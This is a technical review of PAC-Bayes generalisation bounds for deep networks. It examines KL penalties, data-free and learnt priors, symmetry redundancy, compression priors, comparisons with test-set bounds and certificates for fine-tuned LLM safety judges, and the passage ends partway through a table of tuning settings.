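García-Pérez and colleagues keep the surrogate loss and correct its weight. During training they maintain running averages of the error rate and the surrogate loss, and compute the ratio $r$ of the first to the second. They then use the exact formula for the gradient of the error-rate bound, but replace the gradient of the error rate, which does not exist, with $r\,\nabla\hat L_{\text{surrogate}}$. This adds almost no computation, since it only requires counting mistakes on batches that are already being processed. The method assumes that the error rate is proportional to the surrogate loss. The relation was close to a straight line in the run they plotted, though they do not claim that it must be.

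On the fully connected MNIST network, the correction lowered the error certificate from 0.356 to 0.325 and raised the certificate for the surrogate loss from 0.165 to 0.205. The KL divergence rose from 0.052 to 0.136 nats per example, as expected once an excessive penalty is removed.

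## Why the KL penalty holds a deep network near its prior

Even after García-Pérez and colleagues corrected their training for the error rate, their certificate for a fully connected MNIST network was 0.325. Ordinary training takes a network of the same shape below 2% error. A better formula can't close most of that gap, because even the exact bound contains the KL divergence, which adds a penalty for every weight in the network.

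### What one weight costs

If a weight's mean has moved $m$ prior standard deviations and its posterior noise is a fraction $s$ of the prior noise, its share of the KL divergence is

$$\frac{m^2}{2} + \left[\log\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1-s^2}{2}\right].$$

The first term contributes half a nat for a move of one prior standard deviation. The bracket contributes 1.8 nats when the noise is cut to a tenth, but only 0.32 nats when it is halved.

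If a network has 6 million weights and 50,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per example would give a certificate of about 9.5% even with no training errors, so anyone who wants a certificate below 10% can't allow much more. The total is 5,000 nats, or 0.0008 per weight. If every weight keeps its full prior noise, the means can move by only about 0.04 prior standard deviations each (root mean square). If the means stay where they are, the noise can shrink by only 3%. If the nats were concentrated on a few weights, only about 2,200 of the 6 million could move by one prior standard deviation and have their noise cut to a tenth.

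The first term of the KL penalty depends on the total squared distance the means move, not on the number of weights. With 5,000 nats, the whole vector of means can move 100 prior standard deviations. The noise, however, grows with the network. With 6 million weights, the random vector added to the means at each prediction is about 2,450 prior standard deviations long. The means can move only 4% as far, but this can still change the predictions a great deal because training chooses the direction of the move, while the noise is random. The number of weights does matter when they have to be precise, because each such weight adds its own nats to the total.

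### No prior width avoids the problem

A wider prior reduces the KL penalty for moving the means but increases the penalty for reducing the noise. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, shifting a mean by 0.1 adds only half a nat, but networks sampled with that much noise are inaccurate, and reducing the noise adds a large penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise is harmless, but the same shift adds 50 nats.

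Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven prior scales between 0.005 and 0.1. Training became unstable at the largest scales, and the posterior hardly explored the weight space at the smallest. The random initial weights in a layer with 600 inputs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.04, so noise at the workable scales is about as large as the weights.

Choosing the width with hindsight doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose that the trained network tolerates noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, and that training changed the means by $a$ (root mean square). The prior variance that minimises the KL divergence is $a^2+\sigma^2$, and the cost per weight is then

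$$\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

To stay within 0.0008 nats, $a/\sigma$ must be at most 0.04. The network must therefore keep working under noise about 25 times as large as the typical change that training made to a weight. Letting the noise vary across weights relaxes this somewhat, since weights that hardly matter can keep all their prior noise, but the others must still change very little or tolerate a lot of noise.

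### Accuracy on MNIST with a data-free prior

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a four-layer convolutional network from data-free Gaussian priors. They also trained the same networks conventionally, with dropout and a validation set. All figures are percentages. The training error in the PAC-Bayes rows is the stochastic predictor's.

| Network | Training | Training error | Stochastic test error | Deterministic test error | Certificate |
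|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Classic | 15.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 33.0 |
| Fully connected | Quadratic | 9.5 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 31.6 |
| Fully connected | Lambda | 7.4 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 32.8 |
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 0.07 | – | 1.5 | – |
| Convolutional | Classic | 9.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 22.8 |
| Convolutional | Quadratic | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 21.7 |
| Convolutional | Lambda | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 22.0 |
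| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.04 | – | 0.9 | – |

In every PAC-Bayes row, the stochastic predictor does slightly better on the test images than on the training images, so these networks are underfitting. The ordinary networks have a gap of about one percentage point between training and test error, and the penalty removes that gap by stopping the network from fitting the training data.

The deterministic column roughly separates the error caused by noise in the weights from the error caused by poorly placed means. For the fully connected network under the quadratic objective, removing the noise lowers the error from 9.2% to 5.6%. The means account for the remaining 4.1 points above ordinary training. This posterior had a KL divergence of about 8,300 nats over some 838,000 weights, so the root-mean-square shift of its means from the prior means can be at most 0.14 prior standard deviations.

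Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues selected these runs by their certificates, so their grid may have contained more accurate runs. They also give direct evidence that the penalty is responsible. When they used a linear objective that gave the KL term a weight of 0.1, the posterior mean of the convolutional network reached 0.9% error, but the certificate was 36%. Evidently, Gaussian posteriors over the weights do not by themselves prevent a network from being accurate.

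### Collapse on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the penalty can stop the network from training at all. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from data-free priors, using their correction for the error rate. The certificates below are averages over repeated runs.

| Layers | Weights | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Exact | KL per example, exact objective |
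|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 315,722 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 12,266 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.056 |

The best certificates, 0.74 to 0.76, come from stochastic predictors that misclassify nearly 60% of the training images. Training the five-layer network with the quadratic and refined objectives ended with a KL divergence of zero to three decimal places, so the posterior had stayed at the prior and the network had learnt essentially nothing. Larger networks also ended with zero KL divergence and a vacuous bound.

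A short calculation suggests why the exact objective survived longest. An untrained ten-class network has an error rate $p$ near 0.9. When $K$ is small, the exact bound exceeds $p$ by about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)K}$. Let $D$ be the total distance moved by the vector of means, in prior standard deviations. Once the KL divergence is well above the 10 nats or so contributed by the logarithm, $K$ is about $D^2/2n$, and the excess is

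$$D\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the KL penalty raises the bound by about 0.13 percentage points for each prior standard deviation of movement. The quadratic and refined bounds lack the factor $1-p$, so the penalty raises them by about 0.42 points. If movement lowers the training error more slowly than the penalty raises the bound, the bound is lower at the prior than anywhere nearby, and gradient descent stays there. For the five-layer network, the training error may fall by between 0.13 and 0.42 points per standard deviation.

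García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the weak results to a penalty that scales with the number of weights rather than the much smaller number of directions a network uses. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Giving the four-layer network 32 times as many weights raised the best certificate by just 0.02. Adding a fifth layer made two of the three objectives collapse, although that network had only 2,300 more weights than the smallest one. Depth seems to matter more than size here, though three architectures are too few to settle it. This is probably because noise in each layer corrupts the input to the next, so moving the means improves the average prediction less.

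The paper's claim to present the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 is too broad, because earlier work had already obtained such bounds with learnt priors and by compressing trained networks. The claim is plausible if limited to bounds that training minimises directly, starting from a data-free Gaussian prior.

### Very wide networks can ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that some networks return to the prior under variational inference, a Bayesian method that maximises the average log-likelihood of the data minus the KL divergence from the prior. Apart from its scaling and unbounded loss, this objective is a PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed coefficient on the KL term. "Mean-field" means that the posterior treats the network's weights as independent, as nearly all PAC-Bayes posteriors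 do.

"Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data" proves that if the activation function is odd (tanh, for example) and the likelihood is Gaussian, then for a fixed dataset the predictions of the optimal mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the layers widen. The mean-field approximation causes this, since the exact Bayesian posterior of the same wide network does fit the data.

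The proof has two steps. First, the prior itself is an allowed posterior with zero KL divergence and a finite loss, so the optimal posterior can't have a KL divergence larger than the improvement in fit that it brings. This limits the KL divergence to a constant that doesn't depend on width. Second, a fixed KL divergence has less and less effect on a wider network. With one hidden layer of $M$ units and an input $x$ with $d$ components, the average output differs from its average under the prior by at most

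$$\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/d}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

Intuitively, a hidden unit with an odd activation averages to zero unless its incoming weights have moved. To change the average output, training must move both the incoming and outgoing weights, and spreading these small moves over more units reduces their combined effect.

Both steps seem to carry over to PAC-Bayes objectives. The second doesn't involve the objective. As for the first, the prior's certificate on a ten-class problem is about 0.9, and a posterior whose KL divergence exceeds about 2.4 nats per example can't improve on that at any width, even with no training errors.

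None of this explains the MNIST results. At 8,300 nats and with standardised inputs, the limit above falls below 1 only when the hidden layer has about 60 million units. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too loose for ordinary networks, but the effect can appear at much smaller widths than the formula requires. With two training points, at +1 and −1, networks of more than about 1,000 units had average predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. The theorem also assumes a prior centred on zero, whereas the data-free priors above are centred on random initial weights. It also fails for ReLU, the activation Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use. Coker and colleagues give a counterexample, along with another case in which a ReLU network still underfits.

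### How much of the cost is redundant

Many different weight vectors compute the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling every weight entering a hidden unit and halving every weight leaving it changes the KL divergence but not the predictions or the risk. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows with a single hidden unit that such rescaling can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. Some of the penalty therefore reflects how the weights represent the learnt function rather than the function itself.

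Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, split the KL divergence exactly into two non-negative parts. The first compares how the prior and the posterior distribute probability over functions, and the second compares how they distribute it among the weight vectors that compute the same function. A PAC-Bayes bound needs only the first part, which they show is the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any posterior with the same distribution over functions. The paper is theoretical and doesn't offer a way to train on this result. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, prove the same split for continuous symmetries such as rescaling.

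That last theorem limits the gain from removing redundancy. For McAllester's optimal Gibbs posterior, the redundant part of the KL divergence is exactly zero, because weight vectors that compute the same function have the same training error and so keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. The redundant part comes from restricting the posterior to independent Gaussians, not from the PAC-Bayes theorem.

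The KL penalty from one kind of redundancy is easy to bound. Reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, gives 600! equivalent networks. If the prior treats all the units alike, the KL of a Gaussian posterior centred on one ordering includes at most $\log(600!)$ redundant nats from reordering, or about 3,200 per layer. Two such layers could contribute about 6,500 nats, which is large compared with the 8,300 in the MNIST run. But the prior in that run was centred on particular random weights, which already single out one ordering, so reordering should add almost no redundant nats there.

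Rouchouse and colleagues came closest to a usable method. They can't compute the function-level KL divergence for a real network, so they search for the rescaling of the hidden units that minimises the ordinary KL divergence. For a prior centred on zero, the best rescaling is unique and their algorithm always converges to it. The resulting bound is valid because the rescaled posterior is also a posterior.

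They tested this on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, training them with ordinary SGD and computing the bounds afterwards. Typically the KL divergence fell to about a quarter of its value and the bound halved. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

The starting point on MNIST was poor, though. The prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior 0.03, so the noise alone added 3 nats per weight to the KL. For the largest network that is 4.5 million nats, and even a quarter of that would add more than 3 to the square-root bound. If the trained weights had a typical size of 0.04, which is a reasonable assumption, a prior standard deviation of 0.05 would have reduced the total KL to about half a nat per weight without any rescaling.

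Rescaling also offers less to someone who trains on the bound than the results suggest. It turns one independent Gaussian posterior into another with the same training error. Training that adjusts every mean and standard deviation therefore already searches over all the rescaled posteriors, so rescaling could not improve a posterior that minimised the bound. It could still help an optimiser that stops short of the minimum.

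Aladrah and Anselmi instead use the symmetry to design a prior. When many parameter settings give the same predictor, the geometry of that set of settings determines the predictor's weight, and the new prior multiplies a neutral prior by these weights. This lowers the KL divergence only if the trained posterior favours predictors with high weights, so they state an exact condition for the reduction and check it in experiments.

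In a Fourier regression model whose coefficients are each a product of two parameters, the new prior reduced the mean KL divergence by 41% and the certificate by 21%. In a model of query–key attention, the improvement was smaller and depended on the prior scale. Both experiments compare two priors on predictors with the redundancy already removed, so the 41% doesn't measure the reduction from removing it. Training again used ordinary SGD.

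### A prior on data instead of weights

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim, a bound on the KL divergence that doesn't depend on the number of weights. It puts a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions, on the distribution of the data and updates it with the training set. A fixed training algorithm turns each random draw from the process into a trained network, so the process before the update gives a prior over weights and the process after it gives a posterior. Applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between their distributions. The divergence between the posterior and the prior is therefore at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes, which is the same for any number of weights.

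The argument is sound up to this point. To get a numerical value, Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and computes the KL divergence between the prior and posterior distributions of the cell probabilities. For convolutional networks with up to 4.2 million weights, the reported certificates on MNIST are 8.8% to 9.4%.

These figures are not valid certificates. Dividing the space into cells applies a function to the Dirichlet process, so it too can only lower the KL divergence. The divergences for the cells and for the weights are both lower bounds on the divergence between the full processes, and the argument does not show that the first is at least as large as the second. Vashishtha notes among the limitations that the exact divergence is the supremum over all partitions, yet the theorem allows any partition. The formula gives a KL divergence of zero for a single cell, and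 with a uniform base distribution it grows without limit as the cells get finer.

The published results also show the problem. For all six networks tested, from a linear classifier to the largest convolutional network, the certificate is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points, because the penalty depends only on how many images fall in each cell. If a large network were trained until it memorised shuffled labels, the images would stay in the same cells and the formula would put the error below 9%, when the true error would be about 90%. Dziugaite and Roy's bound correctly became vacuous in that situation.

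Vashishtha trained the networks with Adam and did not use the bound as an objective. The bound's penalty is the same for every network, so its gradient is zero and minimising the bound would be the same as minimising the training error.

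## Choosing the prior, and what is then left for the bound to do

The usual way to reduce the KL penalty is to use part of the training data to find a better centre for the prior. This makes the certificates much tighter, but the bound then contributes very little. Critics have argued that the result is a more complicated form of a test-set bound, and on the standard image benchmarks they are mostly right.

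### Training the prior on part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Set aside $n_0$ of the $n$ training examples for the prior. They use half on MNIST, and 50% or 70% on CIFAR-10.
2. Train an ordinary network on those examples, with dropout because this stage overfits easily. (It has its own learning rate, momentum and dropout rate to tune.)
3. Centre a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights, with the same small standard deviation for every weight.
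4. Start the posterior at the prior and train it on all $n$ examples by minimising a bound objective.
5. Compute the certificate on the $n-n_0$ examples that the prior never saw.

The last step is to apply the usual theorem, as Clerico and colleagues also do, with $n-n_0$ in place of $n$ in $K$ and with $\hat L(Q)$ measuring the error on only those $n-n_0$ examples. The guarantee still holds because the prior is independent of those examples.

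Using some of the data to choose the prior leaves fewer examples in the bound's denominator. If half the data goes to the prior, each nat of KL divergence counts double, so the split helps only if it cuts the divergence by more than half. In deep networks, it cuts the divergence by far more than that.

Learning the prior from data is older than its use in deep learning. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor used learnt priors in 2006 to tighten bounds for support vector machines, and Parrado-Hernández and others developed them further in 2012. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) credits Seeger with probably the first use of a data split.

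Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, showed that a prior learnt from part of the sample sometimes gives a tighter bound than the best prior that someone who knew the true data distribution could choose without seeing the sample. For bounds that are linear in the KL divergence, that best prior is the average of the posteriors that training would produce over all possible samples.

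Their example is a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples, with a step size of $1/t$ at example $t$. Most of the input dimensions are pure noise, which accumulates in the weights. Even the ideal data-free prior gives a vacuous bound, because it can't depend on which way the noise in this particular sample pushed the weights. A prior based on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15. Because the step size shrinks, those 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise, so the final weights are nearly predictable after them.

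The weights of a deep network also change most early in training, though less neatly. On MNIST, Dziugaite and colleagues used learnt priors to reach a bound of 11% for Gaussians centred on SGD's weights, compared with a previous best published bound of 46%. Minimising a bound with these priors also gave them more accurate classifiers and tighter bounds than generic priors did.

### What the learnt prior buys, and who did the learning

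Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give the clearest before-and-after comparison. These are their MNIST results for the quadratic objective, with errors and certificates in percent:

| Network | Prior | Test error of the prior's mean | Test error of the stochastic posterior | KL (nats, approx.) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Data-free | 87.9 | 9.2 | 8,300 | 31.6 |
| Fully connected | Learnt | 2.02 | 2.02 | 30 | 2.79 |
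| Convolutional | Data-free | 94.8 | 5.1 | 6,200 | 21.65 |
| Convolutional | Learnt | 1.04 | 1.04 | 3 | 1.55 |

Replacing the data-free prior with a learnt one lowers the convolutional network's certificate from 21.65% to 1.55%, which is a very good guarantee. But the learnt prior already had a test error of 1.04%, and the posterior has the same error. The KL divergence between them is about 3 nats, equivalent to moving a single weight by 2.4 prior standard deviations. The low test error therefore comes entirely from the ordinary training that produced the prior, whereas with the data-free prior, minimising the bound reduced the error from 95% to 5%.

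CIFAR-10 is a better test because half the data is not enough to train a good network, so training the posterior can still improve on the prior. The table gives results, again in percent, for two of the three objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, classic (the tightest certificates) and lambda (the most accurate posteriors).

| Layers | Data for the prior | Error of the prior's mean | Classic: error | Classic: certificate | Lambda: error | Lambda: certificate |
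|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 25.2 | 25.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 37.3 |
| 9 | 70% | 21.7 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 31.3 |
| 13 | 50% | 19.1 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| 13 | 70% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 50% | 16.9 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| 15 | 70% | 14.9 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 21.2 |

The classic posteriors barely differ from their priors. The lambda posteriors are better than their priors in all six rows, by at most 2.1 points (nine layers, 50%) and by about half a point in the two deeper networks with 70% priors. Half a point is not much more than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, but the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that error implies because both predictors are tested on the same images.

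So García-Pérez and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that these posteriors bring no increase in performance on CIFAR-10. They left learnt priors out of their own study for this reason, calling the approach equivalent to a train-test split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. Accuracy does improve in some rows, but the certificate loosens, with each lambda certificate 4 to 8 points worse than the classic one beside it.

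It is also unclear whether the bound causes the gains. The posterior trains on all 50,000 images and the prior on 25,000 or 35,000, so the posterior might improve just from seeing more data. In a rough comparison, a prior trained on 70% of the data has a lower error for every architecture than the best of these posteriors built on a 50% prior (21.7 against 23.1, 15.9 against 17.4, and 14.9 against 16.2). Adding 10,000 images to ordinary training therefore lowered the error more than training on all 50,000 with the bound objective.

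### The best possible bound depends only on the prior's training errors

If networks are drawn at random from the prior, their training errors form a distribution between 0 and 1. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest value any posterior can achieve depends only on this distribution. The architecture, the number of weights and the structure of the data affect that value only through their effect on the distribution.

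The argument is short. These bounds depend on the posterior through two numbers, its average training error and its divergence from the prior. Take all the networks that share some training error, and suppose that the posterior favours some of them over others, relative to the prior. Spreading the posterior's weight over them in the prior's own proportions leaves the average training error unchanged. It can't increase the divergence, because the KL divergence is convex. So the best posterior is the prior reweighted according to training error alone, and finding it is a problem about distributions on a line. (A few bounds that use more than the average error, such as those based on the variance of the loss, escape the theorem.)

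They also proved that the best bound stays the same or improves when the prior shifts probability towards lower training errors. A Gaussian posterior can't do better than the best posterior of any shape, so these are limits on what bound-based training can achieve.

The theorem doesn't imply that the posterior is useless. For a counterexample, Picard-Weibel and colleagues use a bound due to Catoni, with a constant $\tau$ fixed in advance:

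$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac1\delta\right] + \frac{1}{8n\tau}.$$

A prior gives probability one half to each of two predictors. On a sample of 500 examples, one predictor makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. The best posterior puts almost all its probability on the perfect predictor, so its KL divergence from the prior is about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.062$. The prior's average error on the sample is 0.25, so no test-set bound on the prior could go below that. A prior that puts all its probability on a single predictor with 10% error has a much lower average error, but its bound is higher, at 0.155.

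A prior therefore needs to put some probability on very good predictors, and it hardly matters how bad the rest are. The example makes PAC-Bayes look a bit better than it is, since Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the two predictors gives 0.061. But it does show a disadvantage of a learnt prior with a small standard deviation. Nearly every network drawn from such a prior has about the same training error, so the posterior has no much better networks to move to. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, lowering their average by $t$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $t^2/2$ nats, and the standard deviation of the errors is tiny.

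It may also explain a result that puzzled Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The KL divergence generally fell as their CIFAR-10 networks got deeper, even though it sums over more weights. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that the deeper priors were better, so there was less to gain by moving away from them.

They calculate that a guarantee of 1.5% error on MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, requires the prior to put a probability of more than $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on networks with a training error below 1.65%. That is a lot for a prior that contains no information about digits. Guessing every label at random would achieve such an error with probability below $10^{-50{,}000}$. Even if the images were already sorted into 20 clusters, each containing images of only one digit, guessing the digit for each cluster would achieve it with probability of about $10^{-20}$.

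The theorem is sound, but this number comes from Catoni's bound and is far too strict for the certificates that people actually compute. Under the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, a posterior with no training errors has a certificate of 1.5% when $K = -\log(1-0.015) = 0.0151$. That allows 907 nats in total, of which the bound's logarithmic term takes up about 10. Restricting the prior to networks with no training errors gives a posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is the logarithm of one over those networks' prior probability, so a probability of about $10^{-390}$ would be enough. The 20-cluster prior, which fails the published requirement by eight orders of magnitude, would get a certificate of about 0.1%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues warn that tighter bounds require less from the prior. They also point out that uninformed priors could miss even a threshold near $10^{-300}$, and random guessing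 still misses by a huge margin. The prior must therefore contain some information about the task, but considerably less than the MNIST figure suggests.

### A plain test-set bound on the prior

The examples held back from the prior could serve a simpler purpose. The prior's mean is an ordinary network that has never seen them, so its error $\hat p$ on them gives a test-set bound, the largest $b$ with

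$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\,\|\,b) \le \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n-n_0}.$$

Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared 14 published PAC-Bayes certificates with learnt priors to the corresponding test-set bounds, and the test-set bound was tighter in 13 cases. For the convolutional MNIST network, the test-set bound was 1.20% and the certificate 1.55%. The exception was the Electricity data set, where the certificate was 22.3% and the test-set bound 22.9%.

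Their table lists 30,000 and 18,000 held-back examples for CIFAR-10, as if the training set had 60,000 images. It has 50,000, so the correct numbers are 25,000 and 15,000. Correcting the table's errors leaves the test-set bound below the certificate in all six CIFAR-10 rows. For the nine-layer network with a 50% prior, the bound rises from 25.83% to 25.90%, and the certificate is 29.01%. The gap is smallest for the 13-layer network with a 70% prior, where the table also gives the prior's error as 15.78% instead of 15.87%. Fixing both mistakes raises that bound from 16.49% to 16.65%, and the certificate is 17.58%.

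A more serious weakness is that, for the image data sets, the formula uses the error on the official test images in place of the error on the held-back training images, so these are not quite bounds anyone obtained. This is easy to avoid by computing the bound from the 10,000 official test images instead. The bound for the 13-layer network is then 16.8%, and the test-set bound is still better for all eight of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

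(The certificates may be a little too low themselves. For the 15-layer network with a 70% prior, the published training error and KL divergence give 17.1% with 15,000 examples, and the published certificate is 16.7%. A correction would widen the gap.)

The pattern arises because the PAC-Bayes certificate starts out looser than the simple test-set bound. If the posterior equals the prior, the certificate is a test-set bound with a larger logarithm, about 9.5 nats for 30,000 examples instead of 3.4. Adding noise to the weights and estimating the error from sampled networks loosen it further. To give a tighter bound than the simple one, the posterior has to reduce the error by enough to offset all this and its own KL divergence from the prior.

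The PAC-Bayes posterior learns from every example and still gets a certificate, whereas a test-set bound certifies a network trained on only part of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues both stress this difference. But a posterior 3 nats from its prior has learnt almost nothing from the second half of MNIST, and a test-set bound doesn't require holding out half the data. With 6,000 images held out, a network with 1.04% error gets a bound of about 1.4%, already better than the 1.55% certificate, and it can train on 54,000 images instead of 30,000. The difference matters more for the lambda posteriors on CIFAR-10, which did learn from the extra data, but their certificates are loose.

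### Compression-based priors

A prior needs no data if it favours good networks for some general reason. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, gave higher prior probability to networks with shorter descriptions. If a program of $l$ bits reproduces the network, the KL divergence for a posterior concentrated on that one network is at most

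$$l\log 2 + 2\log l.$$

A kilobyte therefore adds about 5,500 nats, or 0.11 nats per example on CIFAR-10. To get a network with millions of weights down to this size, they restrict training to a random subspace. They write the weights as $w = w_0 + Av$, where the random starting point $w_0$ and the random matrix $A$ are fixed, and train only the much shorter vector $v$. Then they round the entries of $v$ to a few values, which are also learned, and compress the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. They choose the length of $v$ and the number of values to get the best bound, and encoding those choices adds a few bits to the description.

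Without using any data to choose the prior, this gave certificates of 11.6% on MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10. For data-free Gaussian priors, the researchers list earlier results of 21.7% and 90.0% from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and the 2025 certificates of García-Pérez and colleagues on CIFAR-10 were still about 74%. As expected, the bounds got worse when the researchers shuffled the pixels of the images and better when the network had been pretrained on other data.

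Lotfi and colleagues also tried learnt priors, and got error bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10. More than two years before Picard-Weibel's table, they showed that a Hoeffding bound on the learnt prior alone matched or beat earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds on CIFAR-10. They argued that data-independent bounds are more informative than data-dependent ones about why networks generalise.

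*Position* (2025), a critique of many generalisation measures, disputes even that. Modern networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, but the compressed ones have a large training error, so a tight bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises. *Position* also found that the KL divergence hardly changed with the size of the training set, and criticises it for failing to capture how a learning problem changes with more data. The first objection seems stronger to me, as a task could well need a description of roughly fixed length regardless of the number of examples. Neither objection affects the validity of the certificate, which covers the compressed network rather than the original.

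This is quite far from training by gradient descent on a bound, though. The bound is mainly used to choose how much to compress.

### A pretrained model as the prior

Pretraining is another way to get a good prior without splitting the data. A model trained on other data does not depend on the new sample, so the bound penalizes only the change made to it. A prior based on this model can also put a lot of probability on good predictors, as the theorem above requires.

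*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applied this to safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. It took five existing judges from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and adapted each to four labelled data sets. The original weights are part of the fixed decoder, so they add nothing to the length of the description. The description includes only the compressed adaptation and whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild it, such as a random seed.

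LoRA, the standard method of adaptation, adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. Its descriptions are far too long, taking 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest data set. The researchers' variant, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer, and fixed random matrices turn that number into changes to all the layer's weights. In its smallest form, for a Llama Guard model with 32 layers, it stores 32 numbers at 2 bits each and one shared 16-bit scale. The total is 80 bits, or 55 nats, which is 0.07 nats per example on the smallest data set.

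The ranges below cover the five judges. The certificates are for the error rate and hold with 95% confidence.

| Data set | Examples | LoRA: test error | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.178–0.322 |
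| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 |

The BeaverTails certificates are tight, at most about 2 points above the test errors. They apply to the single judge that someone would deploy, without drawing random weights, and they are computed on the same sample used for training. LoRA's certificates were vacuous in every case.

Lamb and colleagues fine-tune with the ordinary log loss, round and compress the adaptation, and only then evaluate the bound, so the bound is not their training objective. They do use it to choose among a small number of configurations (how many numbers per layer, how many bits for each), which adds at most 5 bits. With Llama Guard 1B, they compared this with choosing on a 10% validation split. The average test error was 0.217 when they selected by the bound and 0.209 when they selected by validation. On Egida the difference was larger, 0.204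 against 0.168, because selecting by the bound led to a very short description.

Their main empirical claim is that the certificate's tightness depends more on the size of the adaptation than on the size of the underlying model. Across five judges, four data sets and two losses (the second is the squared error of the predicted probability), ranking five kinds of adaptation by description length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate in 39 of 40 cases. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40. But much of this follows from the formula, which includes the description length as a term and does not count the underlying model's weights. On small data sets, the ranking was therefore almost inevitable.

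Test error went the other way. For every judge and data set in the table, the LoRA judge with the vacuous certificate made fewer errors than the LoRA-GT judge with the good one. The researchers describe the loss in accuracy as generally slight, which seems generous. On Egida it was 3 to 9 points, and for Llama Guard 1B on Aegis the error went from 0.118 to 0.282. (They picked each LoRA configuration by its test error, which exaggerates the gap a little.)

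Test-set bounds compete well with PAC-Bayes bounds here too. Lamb and colleagues find that the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter when very little data is held out, by up to 0.27 on Egida, but that the test-set bound is tighter once about 10% is held out on the two small data sets, and 1% on Aegis. On Egida, 10% is 79 examples. If a LoRA judge trained on the rest had 10% error on those 79, its test-set bound would be about 20%, compared with 36% or more for the certified LoRA-GT judges.

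## The settings to tune, counted against ordinary SGD

With a learnt prior, bound-based training takes two training runs, and the theorem doesn't supply the settings for either of them.

### What each setting does

The values below are the ones that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Why it exists | Values | Sign of a bad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior scale | Sets the initial noise and the penalty for moving the means | Seven, from 0.005 to 0.1 | Too high: unstable training. Too low: the posterior hardly explores |
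| Prior's share of the data | Trades a better prior against fewer examples for the certificate | 50%, and also 70% on CIFAR-10 | Too low: an inaccurate prior. Too high: each nat loosens the certificate more |
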